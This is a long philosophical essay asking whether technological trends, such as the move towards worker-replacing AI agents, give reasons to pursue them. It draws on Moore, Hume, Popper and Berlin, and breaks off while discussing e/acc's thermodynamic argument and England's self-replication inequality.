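# Whether technological trends give normative reasons to pursue them

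## What would it mean for a technological trend to give a reason?

People who argue for developing a technology often appeal to where it is heading. They observe that computing is getting cheaper or that machines are taking over more tasks, and conclude that somebody ought to help the process along. Versions of this argument go back at least to Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who drew lessons for conduct from evolution, and the philosophers G. E. Moore and Karl Popper wrote well-known replies in the twentieth century. Today the argument is common in disputes over artificial intelligence (AI), where some developers and investors hold that advanced systems are coming whatever anyone decides and that people should therefore build them sooner. Whether any such inference works depends partly on what it means for a trend to be a reason.

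An engineer has money and staff for one product. She can build AI agents, meaning systems that carry a whole job through without a person, so that her customers can employ fewer people. Or she can build tools that help the people who already do those jobs. A colleague tells her that agents are where the technology is going. (The case adapts a choice that Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, describe at their own company, Mechanize.)

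She cannot easily compromise between automation and collaboration. According to The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026), an AI system either automates a given task or collaborates on it, depending on how it is designed and used, and one that tries to automate the task and fails is also a bad collaborator because it gets in the way of the operator's expertise. The tools on her list would be what the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson call pro-worker technologies, defined as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker*, 2026).

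### Kinds of reason

Suppose she builds the agents and a friend asks for the reason. She could give several answers, because "reason" has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* first distinguishes normative reasons from motivating reasons. Normative reasons favour or justify an action in the judgment of a well-informed, impartial observer. Motivating reasons are those that the person acting takes to favour the action and is guided by. An explanatory reason, more broadly, is any fact that helps to account for what she did.

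All of these can be present at once. If agents would take over night shifts that wear out the people who work them, that is a normative reason to build agents, even if the engineer has never thought of it. If she builds them because she believes her colleague, the direction of the technology is her motivating reason. If the remark persuaded her only because she had just spent a week at a trade fair full of agent demonstrations, the trade fair is part of the explanation, though she would never cite it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Galahad, whose false beliefs and crazy desires explain why he labours at something wholly pointless, though nothing justifies his doing so.

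So a trend may explain why thousands of engineers are building agents and still leave open whether any of them should. The question here is only whether trends give normative reasons. A normative reason counts in favour of an act, but other reasons may outweigh it, so a person can hold that the trend gives the engineer some reason to build agents and also that she ought to build the tools instead.

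Normative reasons can also be ultimate or derivative. A derivative reason holds only because of some further reason, while an ultimate reason doesn't depend on one. The fact that an operation would end a patient's pain is one of the best candidates for an ultimate reason. The surgeon's free hour on Tuesday is a reason to book the operation then, but only because of the pain. If the pain stops on Monday, the free hour is no longer a reason to book. In the engineer's case, the fact that customers already pay for agents seems derivative too. It matters if sales serve something else worth having, such as her staff's wages.

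A derivative reason may matter because of what it helps bring about or because of what it shows. The free hour helps bring about the operation. A scan that reveals a tumour is a reason to operate because it shows the tumour is there, though the scan itself doesn't cure anyone. A trend could in principle be a reason in any of these ways, and people who appeal to trends seldom say which they mean.

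### Feasible, trending, inevitable, desirable

The phrase "where the technology is going" is just as ambiguous about the facts. The colleague may mean only that agents are feasible, so that someone could build them with present knowledge and enough money and effort. He may mean that there is a trend towards them. A trend is a sustained pattern of past change in one direction, which may not continue. Examples are the falling cost of computing and a steady lengthening of the tasks that agents complete unaided. He may mean that agents are inevitable, so that they will come about whatever people decide. (The view that some technology, usually advanced AI, is inevitable in this sense is called inevitabilism.) Or he may mean that agents are desirable, so that a world with them would be better than one without.

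People often confuse the claims that something is a trend, that it is inevitable, and that it is desirable. Luke Munn's *Automation Is a Myth* picks out a typical case, the claim that much of the future of work is "inevitable" because of "technological trends that are already in motion". This infers inevitability from a trend without further argument, but trends can end, as a child's growth does. Nor does inevitability imply desirability. In *The inevitability fetish*, the Substack writer jodi7768 separates three thoughts that talk about AI tends to merge: that nobody can stop it, that nobody should stop it, and that everybody should extend it as fast as possible. The first thought is true of death. Doctors and ethicists debate the second when they argue over how long to prolong a life full of suffering, and only a monster would think that everybody should spread death as fast as possible.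 Barnett and colleagues do separate inevitability from desirability, and argue for the desirability of full automation under its own heading.

To be testable, a claim of inevitability also needs a specific description of the outcome, a date or at least a period, and a range of choices that would not change the outcome. The description matters because "some agents will exist" is far easier to defend than "agents will replace most office workers", and, as jodi7768 points out, the inevitability of something does not settle what form it will take. The range of choices matters because agents might be unavoidable for the engineer, who can do nothing to keep them off the market, but avoidable for a group of governments acting together.

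Technological determinism is easy to confuse with this idea. In the broad sense, it is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner states its strongest form as two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all patterns of social life, and that changes in technology are the single most important source of social change. Both hypotheses are about technology's effects on society, so someone could accept them and still think that a legislature could keep worker-replacing agents from being among the technologies that have those effects.

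### From "can" to "ought"

The most direct argument from a fact about technology to a reason appeals to feasibility rather than to trends. Hasan Ozbekhan, a theorist of planning, attacked this argument in *The triumph of technology* (1967), an essay for the System Development Corporation. Its subtitle, "'can' implies 'ought'", names the assumption he opposed. The phrase reverses the familiar ethical principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Under the reversed principle, feasibility would be enough to create a duty, so people would have a duty to use every new capability.

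Ozbekhan saw the assumption in a civilization that had come to view technology as triumphant, and he proposed that planners change the order of their work. In *The Triumph of Technology*, he says they should establish norms first and then assess feasibility in light of those norms. This would free policy from the "prison" of "expediency" and let people judge it by its "relevance". The engineer would first ask what work in her customers' offices ought to be like, and then which systems could bring that about. Planners would still use feasibility to rule out options, but no longer to generate them.

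J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime atomic bomb laboratory, came close to saying that he had reasoned from "can" to "ought". In 1954 testimony to the Personnel Security Board, quoted in *Autonomous Technology*, he was asked whether his qualms about developing the hydrogen bomb had grown as it became more feasible. He said the opposite had happened. The 1949 programme made doubtful technical sense, so a person could still argue that the country should not want the bomb even if it could have it. The 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", and it seemed clear to him that "one had to at least make the thing" and decide afterwards what to do with it. This is weak evidence, because it is one man's recollection at a hearing on his own loyalty and he set aside the question of use. Still, by his account, whether to want the bomb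 was an open question only while the physics was doubtful. The technical progress explains why he changed his mind, but Ozbekhan's criticism casts doubt on whether it justified building the bomb.

Feasibility is a weaker premise than a trend. Whatever has happened repeatedly must have been possible, so a trend towards agents shows that every stage reached so far was feasible (though not that the end point is, since a run of ever longer tasks does not prove that a system can take over a whole job). But a technology can be feasible without any trend towards it. Winner recalls Hero of Alexandria, the ancient inventor who built early versions of the steam engine and of a cart on wooden rails. These were the main elements of a railway, but no railway followed. The cart was used to wheel a god onto the stage in plays, and the engine remained a toy. A trend also shows that people have taken one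 step after another in the same direction, usually paying to do so. Ozbekhan's objection to "can implies ought" therefore does not dispose of arguments from trends, even if it is entirely sound. A person may accept it and still suspect that decades of choices in one direction give some reason to continue.

Writers sometimes use "the technological imperative" to name the assumption that Ozbekhan attacked, but Winner uses it for what a technology requires in order to work. Cars need fuel, repair shops and roads, and there was no shortage of hearts until surgeons could transplant them. On his account, anyone who wants a result and has chosen a means to it must supply everything that the means needs. These reasons are purely derivative, since the reason to build a power plant depends on the choice to run a society on electricity. Winner adds that once people's survival depends on the system,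 they stop feeling that these reasons depend on a choice, and they treat refusal as malice or madness. If the engineer's customers reorganize around agents, somebody will have strong reasons to supply monitoring software, insurance and electricity, but none of those was a reason to start.

### Four routes from trend to reason

The colleague's remark is about what is happening or will happen, and something has to link it to "so build agents," which is about what to do. Each argument below supplies a different link, in italics, that speakers usually leave unstated.

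1. The argument from direction. AI development is moving towards agents that replace workers. *Hidden premise: it is good in itself to move further in the direction in which a technology is developing.* So the engineer has a reason to build agents.
2. The argument from evidence. AI development is moving towards agents that replace workers. *Hidden premise: technologies tend to develop towards what is good, so their direction is a sign of what is good.* So the engineer has a reason to build agents.
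3. The argument from inevitability. Agents will replace workers whatever anyone does. *Hidden premise: if nobody can avoid an outcome, that is a reason to help bring it about.* So the engineer has a reason to build agents.
4. The argument from replaceability. If the engineer does not build agents, another company will. *Hidden premise: if others would bring about an outcome anyway, that is a reason to bring it about oneself.* So the engineer has a reason to build agents.

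Only the argument from direction makes the trend an ultimate reason, which commits its defender to an odd claim. Suppose two futures gave everyone the same health, wealth and leisure, but one was reached by following the trend and using agents, and the other by going against it and using tools. The first would have to be better simply because the technology was heading there. The defender also has to answer the claim, known as the is-ought gap, that purely factual premises never yield a conclusion about what ought to be done. And she has to say which direction counts, because the same record might show movement towards autonomy, cheaper computation or wider use, and tools could continue either of the last two trends.

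According to the argument from evidence, a trend gives a reason in the way a thermometer reading gives a reason to wear a coat, which it does only because the reading follows the temperature. A defender of the argument must show that the process behind the trend responds to what is good, so that development would have turned elsewhere, or at least slowed, if agents had been bad for people. She must also specify whom the trend is good for, because purchases reflect what buyers want, and the clerk whose job disappears may not be among the buyers. If the engineer has already studied the effects of agents directly, the trend must also add evidence to what she found.

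A defender of the argument from inevitability must first show that the outcome is unavoidable, under a description and by a date that matter to the engineer's decision. The defender must then identify what her help would achieve. If agents will replace workers whether or not she helps, her work can only affect something else, such as when they arrive, how well they work, or perhaps who profits. The defender must also show that this is worth affecting, and her reason to help will come from that.

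The replaceability argument starts from a weaker premise than the inevitability argument. It requires only that someone else be ready to step in, which could be true even if all the companies together could refrain. But its defender must show that the substitute would do nearly the same work at nearly the same time, and must settle whether this gives the engineer a reason to build agents or only removes one reason against it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, tried to give a positive reason. In a passage from 1947 that Winner quotes, he wrote that the new techniques "belong to the age" and that holding them back would only leave them to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". His argument depends on the claim that those engineers would do worse, which needs its own evidence. Fear of what others might do can also support restraint. When molecular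 biologists halted part of their DNA research in 1974 and 1975, people at their meetings warned that the techniques might soon be within reach of high-school students. That could be a reason to drop the moratorium or to control everyone more strictly.

The last two arguments are about reasons, but either is easily mistaken for an excuse. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago objects that talk of a preordained future leaves people blameless for what they choose to speed up. But a person may be blameless for doing something she had no reason to do, so even a successful excuse would not give the engineer a reason to build.

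### Pursuing a trend and preparing for it

All four arguments are meant to establish a reason to pursue the trend, which means making it more likely to continue, or making it go faster or further. A reason to prepare for the trend is a reason to make things go better if it continues. If a river is forecast to rise, the town beside it has reason to raise the banks, but the forecast gives it no reason to add water. Preparation requires that the outcome have some probability, but often not a high one, and the outcome need not be good. The engineer could accept everything her colleague says about the future, build the tools, and spend part of her budget on finding out how her customers' staff would cope when somebody else's agents fail.

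Preparing for a technology can also be a way of pursuing it. Winner observes that adaptation often comes before the technology that requires it. Modernizing countries have studied industrial ones to learn what conditions a technological order needs, and then created those conditions. A company that stops training junior staff because it expects agents to arrive is preparing in the same way. In a few years it will have nobody to promote and will need the agents. Its decision therefore counts as pursuit as well as preparation, whatever its managers intended, and the case for it has to include a reason to want the agents.

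## Does the direction of evolution or history show which way we ought to go?

Anyone who defends the argument from direction has to explain why moving further along a course is good in itself. Herbert Spencer (1820–1903) came close to giving an explanation when he argued that conduct evolves much as bodies do. Fieser (2001), in *Evolution and Ethics*, sets out the version in Spencer's *The Data of Ethics* (1879). According to Spencer, animals with more complex bodies have more complex conduct, and human beings have the most complex conduct of all. In the last stage of development, people live in such numbers that they are always in one another's company. They become less "militant" and more "industrial", and they learn to cooperate. Spencer concluded that conduct "gains ethical sanction" to the degree that it avoids mutual injury and furthers mutual aid. He expected this development to continue.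 Fairness now means that nobody takes more than his share, but Spencer thought people would eventually hold back from taking more than their share of the satisfactions of helping others.

Because the end state is attractive, it is hard to tell whether it persuades us or the direction of change does. Spencer's changes of mind help separate the two. In *Social Statics* (1851) he opposed public help for the weak and wrote of people not fit enough to live that "it is best they should die". He later held that we have duties to assist the sick, the abused and the poor. He believed in human progress in both periods, so that belief can't explain the change. According to Fieser, Spencer justified the later duties on utilitarian grounds, judging conduct right or wrong by the happiness or misery it leads to, even indirectly.

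Biologists do not agree on the direction either. Darwin thought the apparent movement from simple to complex species was unguided. Edward O. Wilson, who revived evolutionary ethics in *Sociobiology* (1975), saw no movement towards altruism. As Fieser reports, Wilson thought natural selection had left people permanently torn between loyalty to themselves and to their group, a conflict Spencer expected further evolution to settle.

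The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most prominent defender, argued against taking moral direction from evolution in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He held that ethical progress consists in combating the "cosmic process", the natural course of things, which among living creatures takes the form of a struggle for existence. A decent society restrains the strong and tries to fit as many people as possible to survive, whereas the struggle would leave only those best suited to the conditions. Huxley granted that our moral feelings have evolved, but so have our immoral ones, and the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. We therefore cannot decide which feelings to prefer just by knowing how they arose.

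One objection to Huxley is that human beings are part of nature, so a society that protects its weak members is part of the cosmic process too. Huxley accepted this. He compared society to a garden, which a gardener maintains against the same natural forces that produced the gardener. John Dewey developed the objection in 1898, arguing that fitness depends on the environment, which for human beings includes other people, who may well favour the kind and the honest. This weakens Huxley's contrast between nature and ethics, but it doesn't show that Spencer was right, since societies have also favoured informers and slave traders. Huxley couldn't derive his own advice from biology alone either. A description of the cosmic process doesn't imply that we should combat it, any more than it implies that we should follow it, so his advice depended on an independent view of what a good society is like.

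### Moore on the natural and the evolved

G. E. Moore took up the same question ten years later in *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He argued that many moral theories commit the naturalistic fallacy of identifying goodness with some other property, such as being pleasant or being more evolved. Moore held that goodness is simple and that nobody can define it in other terms. His argument was that if "good" meant "natural", asking whether a natural thing is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But the first question is open, since people can ask it seriously and the answer is sometimes no.

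Moore first considers the idea that we should live according to nature, where "natural" may mean normal. Health seems to support the idea, since it is an organism's normal state and is obviously good. But Moore asks, "Was the excellence of Socrates or of Shakespeare normal?" Exceptional goodness is abnormal by definition, so the normal cannot be the only good. He complains that recent books tried to prove genius abnormal, and so diseased, to suggest that nobody should encourage it. Those books confuse two senses of "healthy". In ordinary talk the word implies approval, while in medicine it means only normal. Treating the two senses as one is like arguing that an Irish bull, which is a kind of joke, must be an animal. The same confusion is possible with a word like "advanced", which can mean either later in a series or better.

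"Natural" may also mean necessary, in the sense of the minimum that life requires rather than what is inevitable. People who recommend a simple life on these grounds hold that we cannot improve on nature. Moore allows that we may excuse an unattractive act because survival requires it, but says that this is no reason to praise the act or to stop there if we can do better. He quotes an ancient dialogue in which one speaker holds up wild animals as models of conduct, and another replies that lions do not love, but they do not philosophise either. Moore adds that a necessary thing is necessary for some end, and nature does not settle which end is highest. He remarks that life may be worth living only because it enables us to study metaphysics.

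Moore argues that the direction of evolution does not show which way we ought to go, because the "fittest" in Darwin's theory are only the fittest to survive. The theory explains why some varieties survive in a given environment and others die out. Whether the survivors are fittest for any good purpose is a further question. If the earth gradually cooled, Moore points out, a species that we think far lower than ourselves might outlast us, and the theory would explain that equally well. Huxley had used a similar example. Moore adds a harsher one, that Europeans supposed their survival at the expense of the North American Indians showed them to be the higher race. He says it showed only that they could kill the Indians more easily than the Indians could kill them.

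Moore then turns to Spencer, who concludes at the end of one chapter that conduct has ethical sanction to the extent that it is peaceful and cooperative, though he has only tried to show that such conduct is more evolved. In the next chapter, Spencer argues instead that more evolved conduct is better only if life brings "a surplus of agreeable feeling", which seems to make pleasure the justification. Moore doubts that Spencer ever chose between the two arguments, because Spencer thought it enough that evolved conduct produces more life and that life is pleasant on balance. That is not enough if pleasure is the only good. Suppose one population enjoys a total of 1,000 years of life at ten units of pleasure a year, and another enjoys 5,000 years at one unit a year. The second has five times as much life but half as much pleasure. Spencer could prefer it only if he valued quantity of life for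 its own sake.

Moore ends by listing three views that link evolution to ethics without any fallacy. One is that evolution has in fact been progress, so that what is more evolved also happens to be better. A defender of this view must go through the changes and show which of them were improvements. Moore calls this "a long and painful investigation", because a process can be good on the whole without being good at every point. The overall judgment also depends on judgments about particular changes, so nobody can use it to decide whether a particular change was good. Even if two centuries of mechanisation have made life better, it does not follow that everything mechanisation increased, such as the number of jobs done without people, was part of the improvement.

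Another permissible view is that being more evolved is a sign of being better. This seems to be Spencer's considered position, and Moore says that establishing it would be a valuable contribution. Spencer would have to say what is good and then show that more evolved things have more of it. If many different things are good, this means matching one complicated set of facts against another. Moore adds that a person who had already worked out what was good would hardly need evolution as a guide. But a sign of goodness could still be useful, though only after somebody had checked it against goodness itself. A doctor who has checked a blood test against diagnoses made in other ways can use it on patients she can't examine so thoroughly.

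Finally, evolution may show what we can attain and how. Moore has no objection to this use, which he calls "humble", but it presupposes that we get our goals from somewhere else. The engineer choosing between agents and tools could learn from falling computing costs that her customers will be able to afford agents next year, but she would still need a reason to want them to have agents.

Moore thinks none of these views would have made evolution seem so important to ethics, and that people were drawn to the stronger view that we ought to go in the direction of evolution "simply because it is the direction of evolution". He traces part of its appeal to people mistaking the rise from lower to higher forms for a law of nature, and revering it as one. Natural selection is a law, in that certain results follow from certain conditions. But the rise from lower to higher forms is a temporary episode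 that depended on the conditions at the start, and under other conditions the same laws would produce decline. (Popper later drew a similar distinction between laws and trends.) Even a real law deserves no reverence merely for being a law, which applies equally to newer arguments from thermodynamics.

### Can facts alone yield an "ought"?

The is-ought gap goes back to David Hume, who observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality reason for a while about what is the case and then, without warning, begin to write about what ought to be. He said that "ought" expresses a new relation and asked how it could follow from statements of such a different kind. Philosophers usually turn his request into the logical principle that no consistent set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what anybody ought to do. The premises have to be consistent because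 a contradiction entails everything.

A. N. Prior published a counterexample to this version of the principle in 1960. "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, since a statement entails any "either-or" statement that contains it. If we count the either-or statement as normative, a fact has entailed a normative conclusion. If we count it as factual, we can add another factual premise, that tea-drinking is not common in England, and the two together entail the normative conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

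Prior was right that the principle is false as literally stated. The usual repair, which Charles Pigden proposed in 1989, is to ask whether the argument's validity depends on the word "ought". Prior's first argument remains valid if we replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs", so its validity doesn't depend on "ought". The validity of the second argument does, but the "ought" was already in a premise. The amended principle is that a conclusion can contain an "ought" on which the argument's validity depends only if the premises contain an "ought" too. A critic of the argument from direction needs only this amended principle. From "AI is moving towards agents" it follows that either AI is moving towards agents or the engineer ought to build them, but she can accept that without learning anything about what to build.

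In 1964, John Searle offered a more natural counterexample in five steps. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." So Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars. So he has placed himself under an obligation to pay. So he is under an obligation to pay. So, other things being equal, he ought to pay. Searle added factual conditions, such as that Jones is not acting in a play, and claimed that the remaining steps follow from what a promise is.

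R. M. Hare replied that the argument relies on a moral principle built into the institution of promising. An anthropologist could report that Jones has made what the locals call a promise, and that by their rules he must pay, without agreeing that anybody ought to follow those rules. We can conclude that he ought to pay only if we also accept the rules. Philosophers still disagree about whether accepting them is a further moral commitment or just part of understanding the word "promise".

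The argument from direction gains little even if Searle is right, because his derivation depends on an act by which somebody takes on an obligation. When a thousand companies each cut the price of computing, they do not promise anyone that it will keep falling. If the engineer told her customers in writing that she would deliver agents by the summer, she may well have an obligation to deliver them, but she would have the same obligation if the rest of the industry had turned to tools.

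But Hume's gap is a weaker objection than people often suppose. It concerns what follows logically, and a patient's pain is a reason to operate even though it doesn't entail that the surgeon should. So a defender of the argument from direction could accept Hume's point and still say that a trend is a reason to continue it. That view is logically consistent, but it's very hard to believe once we look at cases. If the earth cooled, as in Moore's example, development would be towards simpler creatures. If direction were a reason in itself, any people left would have some reason to help something like lichen replace them.

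### What other theories of value would need

Moore believed that goodness is not a natural property, but many philosophers now reject that view. The argument from direction might be more plausible under a different account of what goodness or reasons are.

Ethical naturalists, who hold that moral facts are natural facts, have a good answer to Moore's open question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that Moore did not distinguish the concept of goodness from the property of goodness. For centuries a competent speaker could wonder whether water was H₂O, because the two concepts differ, but they turned out to be the same substance. Since the 1980s, naturalists such as Richard Boyd and David Brink have defended a similar view of moral properties, on which people discover what goodness is by investigation rather than from the meaning of the word.

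This removes Moore's general objection to identifying goodness with a natural property, but it doesn't show that goodness is the property of being further along a trend. To show that, the naturalist would need evidence like the evidence that water is H2O, which explained why the stuff in rivers boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Being further along a trend explains very little of what we already believe about goodness. Bacteria have become more resistant to antibiotics, for example, and nobody regards the latest strains as an improvement. Naturalists have generally looked to human needs and well-being instead. If one of them is right, a trend matters when it meets people's needs, and the argument still needs the premise that this trend does. It is then an argument about evidence or effects.

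Evolutionary theorists now make a different sort of claim. According to Nuccetelli, in *Moral Knowledge*, they seem able to say that their challenge to ethics does not depend on defining an ethical concept in naturalistic terms or on inferring what people ought to do. They therefore escape Moore's and Hume's objections, but such a challenge does not recommend a direction either.

On desire-based theories, a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve one of her desires, or perhaps a desire she would have if she were better informed. Bernard Williams argued for a view of this kind in 1979. The argument from direction does rather better on these theories. If the engineer wants to see computing go as far as it can, the fact that agents would carry it further gives her a reason to build them, whether or not that would be good. But this reason depends on her desire, so she can't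 use the argument on people who don't share it. If her neighbour wants offices full of people, the same trend gives the neighbour a reason to slow it down. People who appeal to the direction of technology usually mean that everybody has a reason to help, including those who dislike where it is going. A desire-based theory supports this claim only if everyone shares the desire, or would share it on learning more, and opposition to the trend is some evidence that they don't.

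A blog post at Rad Geek People's Daily makes a separate, Aristotelian objection to Moore. It argues that he considers only two senses of "natural", the statistically normal and the necessary for life, and overlooks the teleological one. In that sense, a thing's nature is the end towards which it develops, as an acorn develops into an oak. An acorn that becomes a stunted shrub has gone wrong, however common stunted shrubs may be. On this view, a direction of development does seem to bring a standard with it. Philippa Foot defended a modern version in *Natural Goodness* (2001), arguing that we judge human beings, like other living things, by what their kind needs in order to live well.

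The standard applies to organisms of a kind, though, and neither a lineage nor an industry is an organism. We know what a mature oak is because there have been many oaks, but there has been only one history of computing, so we have no such basis for saying what its mature form would be. A steady direction doesn't show this either. A tumour also grows steadily, and a doctor calls it a disease because she already knows how a healthy body works. A tool's purpose, such as a knife's purpose of cutting, comes from the people who make and use it. The Aristotelian would therefore have to show that technology has an end of its own, that the present trend is healthy growth towards it, and that reaching it is good for us. The last claim needs its own argument because a thistle can flourish, in Foot's sense, without giving the farmer any reason to water it.

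### Siding with the future

The belief that history has a destination is much older than the theory of evolution. Quillette's *The Open Society and Its New Enemies* (2025) traces it from the Apostles, who awaited Christ's second coming, to the Marxists, who looked forward to the fall of capitalism. Karl Popper called this belief historicism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the two forms that worried him most. For Hegel, history was the unfolding of reason, as people worked out the contradictions in their ideas. For Marx, each system of production replaced the last as technology improved, and capitalism would give way to a communist society of abundance, freedom and equality.

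In chapter 22 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper asks what moral theory would go with such a belief. One possibility is that existing standards are right because they exist, which amounts to saying that might is right. The historicist holds a variant that Popper called moral futurism, which says that future might is right and that we should adopt the morality of whichever class or system is going to win. Popper answers that a prediction cannot settle which morality we should adopt. Someone who learns that a certain order is coming may welcome it, prepare for it, or fight it as long as he can, and whether to side with it is a moral question. If might does not make right today, it's hard to see why future might would. For example, a person who foresaw in 1930 that the Nazis would take power in Germany did not gain a reason to join them.

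Popper (1945), in *The Open Society and Its Enemies Volume 2*, warns against relying heavily on a futurist's record of successful predictions, because a faith in progress "can help to bring about what it has predicted". A movement may win partly because enough people joined it expecting it to win. Its victory would then be weak evidence that the theory behind it was true, and no evidence that the movement deserved to win.

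Isaiah Berlin was more concerned with how belief in historical forces affects responsibility. In *Historical Inevitability*, a 1953 lecture published two years later (Berlin, 1955), he argued that we praise and blame people on the assumption that they could have acted otherwise. If impersonal forces fix what everyone does, then our ordinary moral language is largely out of place, and a person who has done something terrible can blame history. Berlin did not claim to have disproved determinism, but he thought that it was unproven and that hardly anyone who professed it lived as if it were true. Philosophers who think that responsibility is compatible with determinism reject his assumption that it requires the ability to act otherwise, since they think it is enough that a person acted on her own judgment. But his lecture also suggests a difficulty for anyone who gives advice based on the direction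 of history, because telling an engineer that she ought to help a trend along assumes that she might not.

Defenders of Hegel and Marx have said that Popper attacked a caricature. Kaufmann (1959) described the popular picture of Hegel as a myth and called Popper's chapter its first comprehensive statement. A better Hegelian argument than "the future is right" starts from the way a form of society can fail by its own standards. In Hegel's example, a master wants somebody to recognise him as a free person, but his slave's recognition is worthless to him because he does not regard the slave as a person. A society in which people recognise one another as equals gives the master what he wanted. The later stage is better by a standard that the earlier one already contained, so the argument needs no standard from outside history. The Hegelian says that the direction of history embodies reason in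 this sense.

Suppose a country abolishes slavery and restores it fifty years later. The restored slavery comes later, but it brings back the master's problem, so a Hegelian would have to call it a step backwards. A stage is therefore better because people recognise one another as free, and its place in the sequence adds nothing. The Hegelian can reply that the two are hard to separate, because people could only find out what freedom requires by living without it. That may well be true, but the argument would then rest on history as evidence of what is good, rather than on its direction. Hegel himself thought that such knowledge comes late. He wrote that philosophy is like an owl that takes flight at dusk, when the day's events are over. On that view, it is little help in deciding what to build next.

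Marxists have their own reply. Socialist Studies, in *Historical Inevitability*, disputes how critics such as Berlin use lines like the *Communist Manifesto*'s claim that the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat are "equally inevitable". Cornforth (1968), in *The Open Philosophy And The Open Society*, a book-length answer to Popper, presents Marxism as a scientific outlook for working out and testing policies. On this reading, Marx studied the development of capitalism to find out what had become possible. Industry had made enough wealth to free everyone from drudgery, and it had also created a class with the power and the motive to claim that freedom. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx wrote that a society which understands its own development can't skip stages but can shorten and ease the birth pangs. This position is sensible, and it is the humble one that Moore allowed,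 in which the direction shows what we can attain and how. The reason to attain it is that people would be free. Popper more or less agreed, writing that "Marx's condemnation of capitalism is fundamentally a moral condemnation" and that Marx hated the system because it resembled slavery.

The predicted course of history may not bring the emancipation it promised, and Popper describes a case in which he thinks this happened. Marx had predicted that workers under capitalism would grow steadily more miserable until they revolted. Communist parties therefore supported workers' demands for better pay and conditions, expecting employers to refuse and the workers to conclude that only revolution would help. But employers often gave way, life improved, and the workers became more willing to bargain than to revolt. The parties then had a reason to want conditions to worsen, since they believed misery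 would bring revolution nearer. When they acted on that belief, the workers stopped trusting them. Popper was hostile to Marxism, and his account gives no dates or places. Still, anyone who follows a direction for the sake of where it leads can face the choice he describes. A party that cared about the workers' lives could have welcomed the higher wages and given up the prediction.

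## Does physics give a reason to accelerate AI?

Accelerationists want capitalism and technology to speed up because of where they expect this to lead, much as Popper's communists came to want misery. The British philosopher Nick Land developed the idea in the 1990s. According to an essay in e-flux, Land dismissed politics as sentimental and thought capitalist innovation alone should be enough to drive revolutionary change. He did not claim that people would benefit, and in *Meltdown* (1994) he described a "technocapital singularity" capturing the earth and predicted that nothing human would make it out of the near future.

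Noys, a critic of accelerationism, writes in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) that he coined the term more than ten years ago. He defines it as a cultural movement that embraces technology and abstract thinking to "punch through to a postcapitalist future". That definition fits the left-wing accelerationists of the 2010s better than it fits effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose supporters want AI developed without regulation and are happy for capitalism to continue. Noys counts e/acc as a right-wing form of the movement that borrows from Land and from science fiction. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, e/acc began in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it. The podcast Manifold identifies Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and quantum computing researcher.

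### The argument from thermodynamics

Jezos set out the physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points. They rely on two terms. Free energy is energy that can do work. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit what an observer can see of it, and it rises when, for example, an engine burns petrol and the heat spreads out. With its unstated premise in italics, the argument goes like this:

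1. Life arose through dissipative adaptation, in which matter rearranges itself so as to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy.
2. The universe therefore makes futures exponentially more probable if matter in them captures and dissipates more free energy.
3. Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation, because it lets living things find patterns that lead them to resources.
4. Capitalism is a form of intelligence too, because competition moves resources to the companies and states that are most useful to civilization.
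5. Free competition adapts better than central control, because adaptation needs variance and control suppresses it.
6. *We ought to help bring about the futures that the universe makes more probable.*
7. So we ought to accelerate technology and markets, including AI.

Jezos comes closest to stating the italicised premise when he writes that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". He uses Land's phrase "technocapital singularity" for the end of the process, and credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. He has no particular loyalty to biological life. He thinks consciousness must move into machines to spread to the stars, and that working directly on this is one of the best things a person can do.

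The premise about intelligence is doubtful regardless of the physics, because whether intelligent beings capture more energy depends on what they want. Intelligence helps animals find food and companies find oil, but it also helps people insulate their houses, which then use less free energy.

### What England's inequality bounds

The physicist Jeremy England developed the idea of dissipative adaptation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The best-known result in this line of work is in *Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013), where he asks how much entropy something must produce to copy itself.

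Suppose a dish contains one bacterium, and twenty minutes later it contains two. The laws of motion would allow the atoms to retrace their steps, so that the new bacterium fell apart into exactly the food it came from. We never see this because it is fantastically unlikely. Physicists already knew that a microscopic process is more likely than its reverse by a factor that grows exponentially with the entropy the process adds to its surroundings. England extended this to changes that we can observe, such as one bacterium becoming two. The total entropy produced must be at least the logarithm of the probability of the change divided by the probability of its reversal. For a replicator, this becomes

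q/T + s ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies, and δ is the rate at which each one reverts to the exact ingredients it came from. Making one copy releases heat q at temperature T, which adds q/T of entropy to the surroundings, and s is the change in entropy inside the system. In these units, Boltzmann's constant is 1. If a molecule copies itself once an hour and reverts once in a thousand hours, g/δ is 1,000, and each copying must produce at least 6.9 units of entropy.

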